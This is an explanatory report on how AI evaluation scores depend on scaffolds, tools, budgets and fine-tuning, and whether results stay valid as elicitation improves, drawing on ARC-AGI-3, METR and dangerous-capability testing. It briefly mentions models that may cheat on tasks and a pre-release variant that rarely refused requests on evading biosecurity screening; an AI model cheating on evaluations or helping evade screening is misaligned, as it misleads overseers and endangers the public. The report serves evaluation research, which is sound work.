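# Whether AI evaluation results last when a model's abilities keep rising after the test

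## What is measured when an AI model is tested

In an AI evaluation, people give a model a set of tasks and score how well it does them. Developers, government institutes and independent groups run evaluations to compare models and track the field's progress, and companies use some of the results to decide whether and how to release a model. A model's abilities can keep growing after the test as people find better ways to prompt it, connect it to new tools, train it further or let it work longer on each problem. It can then succeed at tasks it failed during the test. Researchers disagree about how much of a test result still holds after these changes, and about whether many such results together amount to lasting knowledge.

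### One model, two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests, ran it on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize published a score of 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with its own standard setup. The run with the standard setup also cost more, at $24,200 compared with $4,100, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

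The percentages measure efficiency by comparing the number of actions the model took on each level with a human baseline. A score of 100% means the model finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished a level. So by one score GPT-6.2 Astra plays these games as well as ordinary people do, and by the other it falls well short of them. The gap is even wider for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 97.5% against 49.8%, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

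The preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, had already raised the question of which score represents a model's ability, with results of 99.9% and 62.7%. Both scores came from running the model in a harness, the software around it, though The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, applied this only to the higher one. ARC Prize built the plainer harness that produced the 62.7%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize does not choose between the two scores. It uses the standard setup to compare models from different companies on identical, minimal terms, and the adapted setup to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it.

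There is a decent case for the lower score of 70.3%, because ARC Prize wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of engineers who build a system around it for one particular test. In trials with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with hand-built software and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the software had supplied the strategy. The adapted setup for OpenAI's models, by contrast, contains nothing about the games. In remarks reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out software made to solve the benchmark but accepted general settings open to every customer, provided the tester reports the settings and the cost. By that rule, the 100% score counts. The 70.3% is useful for ranking companies' models, but someone who wants to know what GPT-6.2 Astra can do has little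 reason to prefer it.

### One agent, one game

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers first set the weights in initial training, where the model learns to predict text using an enormous collection of writing. They then adjust the weights in post-training, using examples and feedback to make the model follow instructions and work through problems. After that, the weights stay fixed unless somebody trains the model further.

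A model's weights do nothing until a computer runs them on some input. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computation it uses while working on a task is called inference compute and is usually counted in tokens. The model outputs only text, so it needs another program to play a game or break into a computer. This program, called the scaffold, feeds the model prompts, reads its replies and carries out the actions in them.

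GPT-6 Astra's runs on s5i5, an ARC-AGI-3 game, show how these parts work together. The player uses on-screen controls to lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms, but nobody explains this to the player. Each turn, the game sends the scaffold a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions. The scaffold puts these into a prompt with standing instructions and whatever it has kept from earlier turns. The computer then runs the weights over the prompt to produce a reply one token at a time.

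Much of that output is reasoning that comes before the move. The tester sets a reasoning level in advance, from "none" to "max", which affects how much inference compute the model uses each turn. With the standard scaffold, changing only this level moved GPT-6 Astra's overall score between 17.5% and 62.7%. The reply must also contain a move in a form the scaffold can read. ARC Prize accepts either ordinary text that includes the name of an available action or a structured reply with exactly one action. For one type of action, the model must add two coordinates between 0 and 63. The scaffold passes the move to the game, the game returns a new grid, and the next turn begins.

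The two setups differ in what they carry over between turns. The model's weights don't change from one move to the next, so the model has only what the next request makes available to it. The standard scaffold carries forward notes that the model chose to write, but not the reasoning behind them. GPT-6 Astra wrote its notes in a dense shorthand of its own, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is a plan for three changes to two mechanisms. The adapted setup preserves the reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses the older part of a long session to make room. The model can then build on its earlier work instead of reconstructing it, which probably explains why the adapted runs performed better and cost less. Where both setups solved the same game at the same reasoning level, the adapted one used 49% fewer tokens.

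Neither score involved tools, which are programs the scaffold runs when the model calls them, such as a code interpreter or a web search. ARC Prize leaves tools off by default and discloses any exception. It also tested GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which has a sealed-off area for running code, and the model wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for navigation, then others for combat, moving patrols, and checking its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no code interpreter.

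An attempt can also end because the model reaches its token budget, the most tokens the test allows. A model that runs out halfway to a solution gets the same failing score as one with no idea what to do. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, therefore checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

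The weights, scaffold, tools, prompts, any further training and the budget together make up the configuration, and every score belongs to a configuration. Elicitation is the effort to choose a configuration that shows the most the model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques. Testers can write prompts that push the model to break a task into parts, give it tools, generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. METR does its elicitation on a small set of practice tasks, where it picks a scaffold and fixes failures caused by the setup, before moving to the larger set used for scoring.

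AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and reports that methods carry over poorly from one model or task to another, which makes it hard to accumulate lessons. Testers can also miss much of what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from before the Astra series, scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Zeng and colleagues raised the score to 95.35% with the same weights by using a scaffold in which the model writes out each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens and plans inside it. They reran the weaker games at a higher reasoning level and kept the better result, which inflates the figure somewhat. But more reasoning alone had not been enough for a high score, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.78% on the semi-private games at the highest level.

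### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A score that is too low does little harm on a puzzle benchmark, but it matters more in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could cause grave harm or seriously help a person do so. These evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI research done by the model itself, which could speed up progress in every other area.

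OpenAI ties decisions to such tests through its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023 to spot advances in capability and plan its response to them. The thresholds that matter here are High and Critical. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI set out two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical in cybersecurity. A model meets the first if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems with no human help. It meets the second if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

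GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model rated Critical for cybersecurity. In response, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, the company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, isolated the model more strictly during development and encrypted the stored copies of it. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI initially restricted the model to defensive work such as reviewing code for security and blocked it from writing exploits, with wider access to come later for vetted users. GPT-6.2 Astra got the same Critical rating in November. OpenAI also rated it High for biology and chemistry and High for AI self-improvement, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety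 document that accompanied the release, groups the evaluations by the threshold they relate to.

OpenAI wrote in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". The rating therefore concerns what the weights can do in a good configuration, possibly one that nobody at OpenAI has tried, but the evidence comes from the configurations its testers ran. When OpenAI first announced that a model might be Critical, it said it could not rule the capability out. So to keep a model below a threshold, a company needs grounds for believing that the model lacks the capability, and failure in one configuration is weak evidence of that if the model would have succeeded in another. Attackers will not all use the tester's configuration either, because they differ widely in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can pay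 for. AISI uses elicitation experiments partly to model this variation.

### One date, a few configurations

Testers work under a deadline because a test meant to inform a release has to finish before it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of one outside assessment of biological risks. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio submitted its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 17 November. The model changed during testing. SecureBio found that an early variant, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them.

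Staff time is also limited. METR runs each task six times, for a total of roughly a thousand runs. In theory these take about a day, but in practice they take at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to review the runs in which the model may have cheated. METR does not promise to cover every notable model. When it updated its page in May 2026, it had no measurements for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

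Cost also limits how many configurations can be tested. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning levels in each of two setups, and the twelve runs cost about $358,000 in total at list prices. Each run cost more than the $10,000 ceiling in ARC Prize's own testing policy, which bases each score on a single run. Twelve is also a small share of the possible configurations. Adding four choices of tools and three token budgets would bring the total to 144. At the same average price, testing them all would cost more than $4 million for one model on one benchmark with one prompt.

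Even a tester with unlimited funds can use only the methods that exist on the day of the test. Next year, someone may run the same weights in a new scaffold and get the model to do tasks it failed this year. The original report will still be an accurate record of the score those weights got on those tasks in that configuration. But a company deciding whether to release a model wants to know what it can do in the hands of anyone who obtains it. If the same weights can do more next year, it is unclear what this year's test establishes about that. It is also unclear whether many results, each tied to its own configuration and date, can together support a more general conclusion.

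## How a model with fixed weights can become more capable

A measurement is non-stationary when the thing being measured changes between measurements. For example, a correct temperature reading from a cooling cup of tea at noon is no guide to its temperature at one o'clock. The same problem arises with fixed weights, because the best score anyone can get from them rises as people learn to build better configurations and can pay for larger ones.

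### Reachable capability

The field has no standard notation for this, so this report introduces its own. Let S(w, m, b) be the average score that a model with weights w gets on some benchmark, using method m and budget b. The method is everything in the configuration except the weights and the budget. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call such methods post-training enhancements and sort them into five types: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains a copy of the model further on a fairly small amount of data, so the original weights w still exist afterwards.

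Reachable capability, R(w, t), is the best score available at date t:

R(w, t) = the maximum of S(w, m, b) over all methods m known at t and all budgets b affordable at t.

R cannot fall as long as people keep their old methods and their budgets do not shrink. Suppose the best score in January came from a certain scaffold at a certain budget. Anyone who still has both in June can run the model the same way and get the same score, and methods invented since then only add options. A new method may be worse, and a longer run may lower the score if the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one, but nobody has to use either.

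Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.) They measure the chance that an agent solves a problem at least once in k attempts, each limited to T rounds of interaction. This chance never falls as k or T grows, because an attempt that succeeds in three rounds still succeeds when the limit is five.

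R can fall when people lose access to something they used. A company may withdraw a model, a search service that a scaffold relies on may close, or a price rise may make long runs unaffordable. A developer can also restrict a model. OpenAI initially blocked GPT-6 Astra from writing exploits, which lowered R for its customers but not for a thief who could run a copy of the weights without the block. A value of R therefore applies to a particular group with a given level of access and money.

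### A worked example

Suppose a tester evaluates one set of weights in January and someone looks at the result again in December. These invented scores are the ones the weights would get with three methods and two token budgets:

| Method | Known since | Score at 100,000 tokens | Score at 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | before January | 20% | 25% |
| Code interpreter | before January | 35% | 50% |
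| Planning scaffold | the summer | 30% | 80% |

In January the planning scaffold does not exist and nobody can afford runs of a million tokens. Only the scores of 20% and 35% are achievable, so R, the best score the same weights could reach with known methods, is 35%. The tester tried only the plain prompt and reported 20%. The elicitation gap, which is the difference between R and the measured score, is 15 points.

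By December the scaffold exists and tokens are cheaper, so all six combinations are available and R is 80%. The gap between R and the January report has grown to 60 points. More careful elicitation in January could have recovered 15 of those points, but no one could have recovered the other 45 at that time. A tester who had tested perfectly and reported 35% would have had a gap of zero in January and 45 points in December.

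The effects of the two changes also depend on each other. R would have stayed at 35% with only the new scaffold and reached 50% with only the larger budget. Someone who tested each change separately would have expected a modest rise from combining them and missed most of the actual increase.

### Other reasons a score can change

A developer can put new weights behind an old name, so w has changed and the two scores describe two models. A benchmark's maintainers can add tasks, repair faulty ones or change the scoring, which makes S a different function. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, mention a case that involves both the model and the scoring. GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates, but Chen and colleagues showed in 2023 that the newer version only formatted its code differently and that the scoring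 did not handle the new format.

A model's score can also change by chance. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may fail a single task because of random variation in its output, ambiguous wording or scoring software that misread the answer. On a benchmark of 100 independent tasks, a model with a true success rate of 50% will often score anywhere from 45% to 55%. A rise from 50% to 56% between two such tests is weak evidence of any change in ability, but a rise from 35% to 80% is far too large to be due to chance.

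A tester can separate these causes by rerunning the old configuration on the old tasks. If it gets the same score as before and a new method beats it on those tasks, R has risen. If the old configuration scores much higher than before, the weights or the test have probably changed. Anyone can run this check on a model with downloadable weights. If a model is available only through a company's service, outsiders have to take the company's word that the weights are the same.

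### Whether the ability was there all along

None of the six scores in the worked example changed during the year. The weights would have scored 80% in January with the planning scaffold and ten times the budget. On one reading, the weights had the ability all along and people only discovered it later. On the other, the ability belongs to the whole system of weights, scaffold, tools and budget, and the system that scores 80% did not exist in January.

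The field's usual vocabulary implies the weights reading. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) refers to "latent capabilities" that people have elicited from models, "sometimes long after initial release". Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares a model to a Formula 1 car, which keeps its chassis and engine for a season while the team improves the rest. In this comparison, the later stages of training mostly draw out what the base model already had from initial training. But the car is faster by the end of the season, so the comparison fits the system reading about equally well.

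Harding and Sharadin give the most careful version of the weights reading. They identify a language model with its parameters and architecture, and treat prompts and scaffolds as background conditions, like the lighting in a room. An expert who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery still has that ability when the light is poor. By their definition, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task. The definition doesn't depend on the date or on whether anyone has found those conditions yet. R(w, t) is then a lower bound on a fixed quantity, and it rises as people discover better conditions.

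Experiments also support this reading, because a very small addition can turn a poor score into a good one. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, looked for the shortest program that gets a model to a given score, counting any examples, prompts or extra weights as part of the program. Their base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the grade-school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark. A program of 4,358 bits raised the largest one, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. That is about 545 bytes, the size of a hundred words of plain text. This is too small to hold a method for understanding and solving word problems, so nearly everything the model needed must have been in the weights already.

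The system reading starts from the fact that nobody uses a model's weights on their own. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as what an AI system can do, and describes techniques that improve a system "without changing the underlying model". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that what a user talks to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than as the abstract model. Harding and Sharadin themselves regard the boundary of a model as largely a convention. They would count part of the scaffold as part of the model if it stayed the same in every evaluation, and they think very complex scaffolding can create a new model.

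Some abilities also depend on information that the weights lack. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. An agent that knows neither the director nor the nationality has to search for the director's name before it can search for the nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, a thousand attempts will not help. The answer comes from the documents, and the weights already contained at most the ability to look it up.

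I doubt more test scores could settle which reading is right, since both are consistent with the same scores. R(w, t) is the best current estimate of a fixed ability if the weights reading is right, and the score of the best system anyone can now build if the system reading is right. The two readings disagree in more unusual cases.

### Weights in a vault

Suppose a company tests a model, then stores its weights unchanged for five years. In the meantime, people invent better scaffolds, and with them the model succeeds at tasks it used to fail.

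The weights reading easily explains the new ability. The weights haven't changed, so the ability must have been present when they were fixed. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* gives the example of a vase that remains fragile even when packed in bubble wrap, and Kittle notes in *On General and Non-General Abilities* that someone can have a general ability without any opportunity to use it. On the system reading, the ability must have appeared when somebody connected the weights to the new scaffold.

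R for a person who gets hold of a copy, however, rose during the five years each time somebody outside the vault found a better method. R can change while the weights stay the same because it describes a relation between the weights and the methods available in the world, just as a woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a child abroad. R is the useful measure for the vault's owner. A thief would arrive with the latest methods, so a lock that was good enough in the first year may not be good enough in the fifth.

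### A tool that does the whole task

Suppose a language model is connected to a chess engine, passes on each position and copies out the engine's reply. S jumps to grandmaster level and R rises with it, but hardly anyone would say that the weights can play chess.

Harding and Sharadin want to exclude this kind of success. In one example, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without adding the numbers. They would change one of the numbers to see whether the answer changes, then reword the question to see whether it stays the same. The model that always outputs 57 fails the first test. The chess relay passes both, though, because a new position brings another good move. A tester would instead have to make the engine return a terrible move now and then. A model that can play chess should reject some of those moves, while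 a relay will copy them all.

Removing the model is simpler still. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information a model has about a task as the length of the shortest program that does the task without the weights, minus the length of the shortest one that does it with them. Normally nobody can measure the length without the weights, but here it is easy because a few lines of code can pass positions to the engine. If both programs can call the engine without its code counting toward their length, they are about equally short and the difference is close to zero.

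The combined system does play chess, so the system reading is correct. But someone deciding whether to release the weights needs to know what they add. If the tool can do the harm alone, withholding the model will not prevent it, so the tool's score without the model should be reported next to R. Most tool use is less extreme than the chess example. When GPT-6 Astra wrote its own navigation program for an ARC-AGI-3 maze, the program did much of the navigating, but it would not have existed without the weights.

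### Fine-tuning that makes a different model

Further training is the hardest case because it changes the weights themselves. Harding and Sharadin count every fine-tuned model as a separate model, because they think tuning an old model and training a new one from the old weights differ only in degree. But if R excluded all fine-tuning for that reason, it would leave out something that anyone with a copy of the weights can do. Including unlimited training is worse, because someone could then overwrite every weight, and R would be the best score of any model with that architecture that people know how to train, regardless of w.

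In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers and the training makes the rewarded ones more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1% and a reward of 1, the wrong answer has a probability of 99% and a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. The right answer's probability is multiplied by about 22,000 and, after rescaling, comes to 99.6%. Yet the original model could already produce that answer about once in a hundred tries. If its original probability had been zero, it would have stayed at zero.

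Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use this formula to separate two effects of training. In their terms, training elicits a capability when it makes behaviour more likely that the model could already produce within a practical budget, and creates one when it brings new behaviour within reach. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a test on 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and solved afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each, which points to elicitation, at least for short training. The paper also found some signs that longer training can add a modest amount of real reasoning.

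Zhai and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning creates ability when an agent has to search in several steps. On 100 questions of the film-director kind, their original model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts and the trained one solved 81, gaining five and losing one. I would not put much weight on this result. On maths problems without the search tool, which were not part of the training, the trained model gained three and lost three, so a few problems can switch between solved and unsolved by chance. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a clearer way for training to create ability. When every attempt at a problem fails, the training has no success to reward. A little guidance from a teacher produces the first successes, which the training can then reinforce, so part of the ability comes from the teacher.

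Another approach is to measure how much information the training adds. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) has the model predict each training answer before learning from it, and adds up the model's loss on these predictions in bits. It then subtracts the loss the finished model would have on the same number of new examples, which leaves the amount of information the model absorbed from training.

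A model that guesses at random on four-option questions has a surprise of 2 bits per question. Suppose training on 1,000 of these questions lowers that to 0.5 bits. If the drop comes all at once after ten questions, the model has absorbed 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits. If the drop is steady over all 1,000, the surprise averages 0.75 bits above its final level, so the model has absorbed 750 bits. Both models start and finish with the same scores, but the first probably needed only a hint about what to do, while the second had a lot to learn. *Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models and finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

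This still does not give a sharp boundary. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed a program of only 4,358 bits to get a good score from Olmo3-32B, but a smaller model, SmolLM3, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. At two bytes per weight, a program that size could replace all of the model's roughly three billion weights rather than adapt them. They found no principled place to draw a line between these extremes, and I doubt there is one. The limit has to be a convention, which the tester should state along with R. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, according to Davidson and colleagues, so one workable convention is to set the limit at 1% and treat a model trained beyond it as a new model that needs its own test.

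## What scaffolds, tools and further training add

After a test, the best score people can get from the same weights may rise a little or a lot, and a large rise makes the old result much less useful. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues analysed fourteen post-training enhancements to find out how large the rise usually is. The original papers used different benchmarks, and there is no way to tell whether ten more points on a maths test are a bigger improvement than five on a test of general knowledge, so the researchers converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect.

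### Compute-equivalent gain

They call this unit compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and measure its score without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

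A gain of 5 means that the enhancement did as much for the score as training with five times the compute.

One of their examples uses the GSM8K maths problems. Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each problem, and a second copy, fine-tuned to judge whether a solution is correct, picked the one to submit. With this verifier, a version of GPT-3 with about 6.7 billion weights beat the 175-billion-weight version, which was fine-tuned on the same problems but had no verifier. Both versions had been trained on 300 billion tokens, so the larger one had used about 26 times as much compute (175 / 6.7). The gain from the verifier is therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold.

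Sometimes the available scores allow only an estimate of how much more training compute would give the same improvement. A later verifier, trained on human ratings of each step in a solution, scored 8 points higher than the older kind. Using 200 times as much training compute had raised the score by 20 points. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, the 8-point improvement is equivalent to using about 8 times as much training compute (200^(8/20)).

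An enhancement can cost compute once, for fine-tuning, or every time somebody uses the model. These three examples from Davidson and colleagues have very different costs:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | more than 20 on questions about facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | the same |
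| Chain of thought: prompting a model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Verifier: choosing the best of 100 solutions | more than 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, but the gains were often narrow. Toolformer showed no significant improvement at translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system. A gain of 20 on one benchmark is therefore not equivalent to training with 20 times the compute, which would usually improve a model at nearly everything.

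Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other papers rather than running experiments. Those papers' authors had an incentive to choose flattering benchmarks, and the gain from chain of thought was smaller when Davidson and colleagues recalculated it with newer models. A high figure can also mean that extra training barely improves a particular score. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting, in which the model submits its most common answer, the estimate on a maths benchmark was 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausible and trust the overall pattern more than any single number.

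The gains need not multiply either. On GSM8K, the fine-tuning in that combination had a gain of 5 alone and 6 with voting added, while on a set of science and maths exam questions voting raised the gain from 5 to 12. Adding six techniques one after another to a billion-weight version of AlphaCode, a programming system, raised the share of problems it solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six lowered it slightly. Multiplying six separately measured gains would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

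### METR's experiment with GPT-4

Compute-equivalent gain cannot be estimated for many agents, because a language model without tools cannot run a command on a computer however much training it gets. In March 2024, METR instead measured how much an agent's success rate rose as people improved the agent, to get a rough idea of how large a safety margin to add to a test result.

METR put together 195 tasks of moderate difficulty in 12 groups. Some required agents to repair a faulty server, build a small website or fine-tune an image model. Others were programming puzzles, two easy hacking exercises, and many research and reasoning questions. METR had not used any of the 195 tasks while developing its agents. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, and performance had levelled off by that point.

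The series began with the GPT-4 base model, which had no post-training, in a simple scaffold that could run commands and Python code. It succeeded at 5% of the tasks. METR then used the same scaffold to test the post-trained versions that OpenAI had released in March and June 2023. The June version succeeded at 30%. The gain from OpenAI's further training was about as large as the gain METR saw when it replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most advanced scaffold.

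METR next kept the June weights and improved the scaffold and tools around them. It switched to OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls, then added tools for editing files, browsing the web, viewing images and structuring the model's reasoning. In the final version, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy of the model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. With these changes, the success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points.

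METR concluded that testers should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before they evaluate it. It concluded more tentatively that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to do these things. Two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

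The 25 points from post-training may be too high, because METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and had picked tasks on which it expected these agents to differ. The 8 points from its own work are more likely to underestimate what others could add. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. Its tasks also resembled the work OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 to do, so there may have been more room for improvement on dangerous tasks that OpenAI had not trained for. METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

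### Better scaffolds for trained agents

A year later, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger gap. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs real software and hidden tests check the repair. The model solved about 33% of the tasks in their simple scaffold, but had solved 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it.

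Pimpale and colleagues limited each attempt to 50 messages and used the same general prompts for every kind of task. The best public scaffolds typically used more inference compute, and many had separate prompts for locating the bug, writing tests and retrying. The 29-point gap shows how much a quick, generic test can miss, but it combines the effects of the scaffold's design, the extra compute and the tailoring to one benchmark.

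In February 2026 METR compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Many people expected the companies' agents to do much better. METR measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a stated success rate. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and with ReAct, a basic loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. It tested GPT-5 with Codex and with Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one.

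To see whether the differences could be due to chance, METR repeatedly resampled its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex came out ahead in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

OpenAI and Anthropic designed Codex and Claude Code mainly for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work with an offer to a user when no user was there, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a bad plan until the last step. METR thinks that small changes to the prompts could help moderately. Its result shows that a simple scaffold can perform about as well as expensively engineered ones, but it covers only two models and does not rule out a better scaffold.

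In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model only a command line. They also reran many of the same model and scaffold combinations with nothing changed, a control that earlier comparisons lacked. Switching the scaffold typically changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same combination.

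On the larger set of easier tasks, eight of the twelve differences between pairs of scaffolds were 5 points or less. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. But OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not continue replies that had hit a length limit. With another model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

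A common argument that a model has untapped ability is that it solves more tasks across several scaffolds than in the best one, but some of that gain could come from the extra attempts. *ReCreate* (2026) reports that one model solved 147 software issues in the best of five scaffolds but 184 in at least one of the five, and attributes the extra 37 to the choice of scaffold. *Pairing Matters* (2026) makes a similar comparison and finds that smaller models fail 10 to 16 tasks in the best of six scaffolds that they solve in another. Without a control that runs the model five times in a single scaffold, it is impossible to tell how many of the 37 issues the other scaffolds made solvable and how many the model solved by luck.

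### A gap of 28 points on general tasks

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found much larger differences outside programming. GAIA's questions require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace ran five models, with three attempts per question, in three scaffolds: ReAct, a planner followed by an executor, and a team in which one copy of the model plans, one acts and one rates the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap on the harder questions, scoring 56% in ReAct and 84% in the team scaffold.

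The 28-point gap excludes 314 runs that ended because Anthropic's service returned an error code that the client software did not recognise. All of these runs were in the two more structured scaffolds. Counting them as failures lowers the three-role scaffold's score to 70% and the gap to 14 points, but this is too harsh because the model might have answered many of the questions. Excluding them is probably too generous, since the error occurred after the model had used the web and so may have affected difficult questions more often. If these runs had succeeded as often as the ReAct runs did, the gap would be about 23 points.

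The tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. On the harder questions, the models made an average of 22 tool calls in ReAct and 9 in the three-role scaffold, so ReAct's clumsier way of finding information may explain much of the gap. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools. With the faulty runs removed, their scores differed by only 1 point for Opus 4.7 and 4 points for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, but by 11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 26 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Anthropic models.

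Starace also switched off the models' reasoning to save money. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may help more when the model cannot reason before it acts, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use. The experiment is good evidence that an off-the-shelf setup can miss a large part of what a model can do on GAIA, though the evidence that the arrangement of roles causes the difference is weak.

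### Safety scores and cyberattacks

The studies so far measure the most a model can do, whereas safety benchmarks mostly measure what it tends to do, such as whether it gives a biased answer or agrees with a user who is wrong. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared direct questions with three scaffolds, using six models and 60,112 scored responses. ReAct and a scaffold with a critic each lowered the average score across four benchmarks by 0.8 points. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate workers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

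Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but when the third scaffold split them up, it accidentally left out the answer options for the workers in most cases. On a sample of 200 questions, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the five models tested, and none for the fifth.

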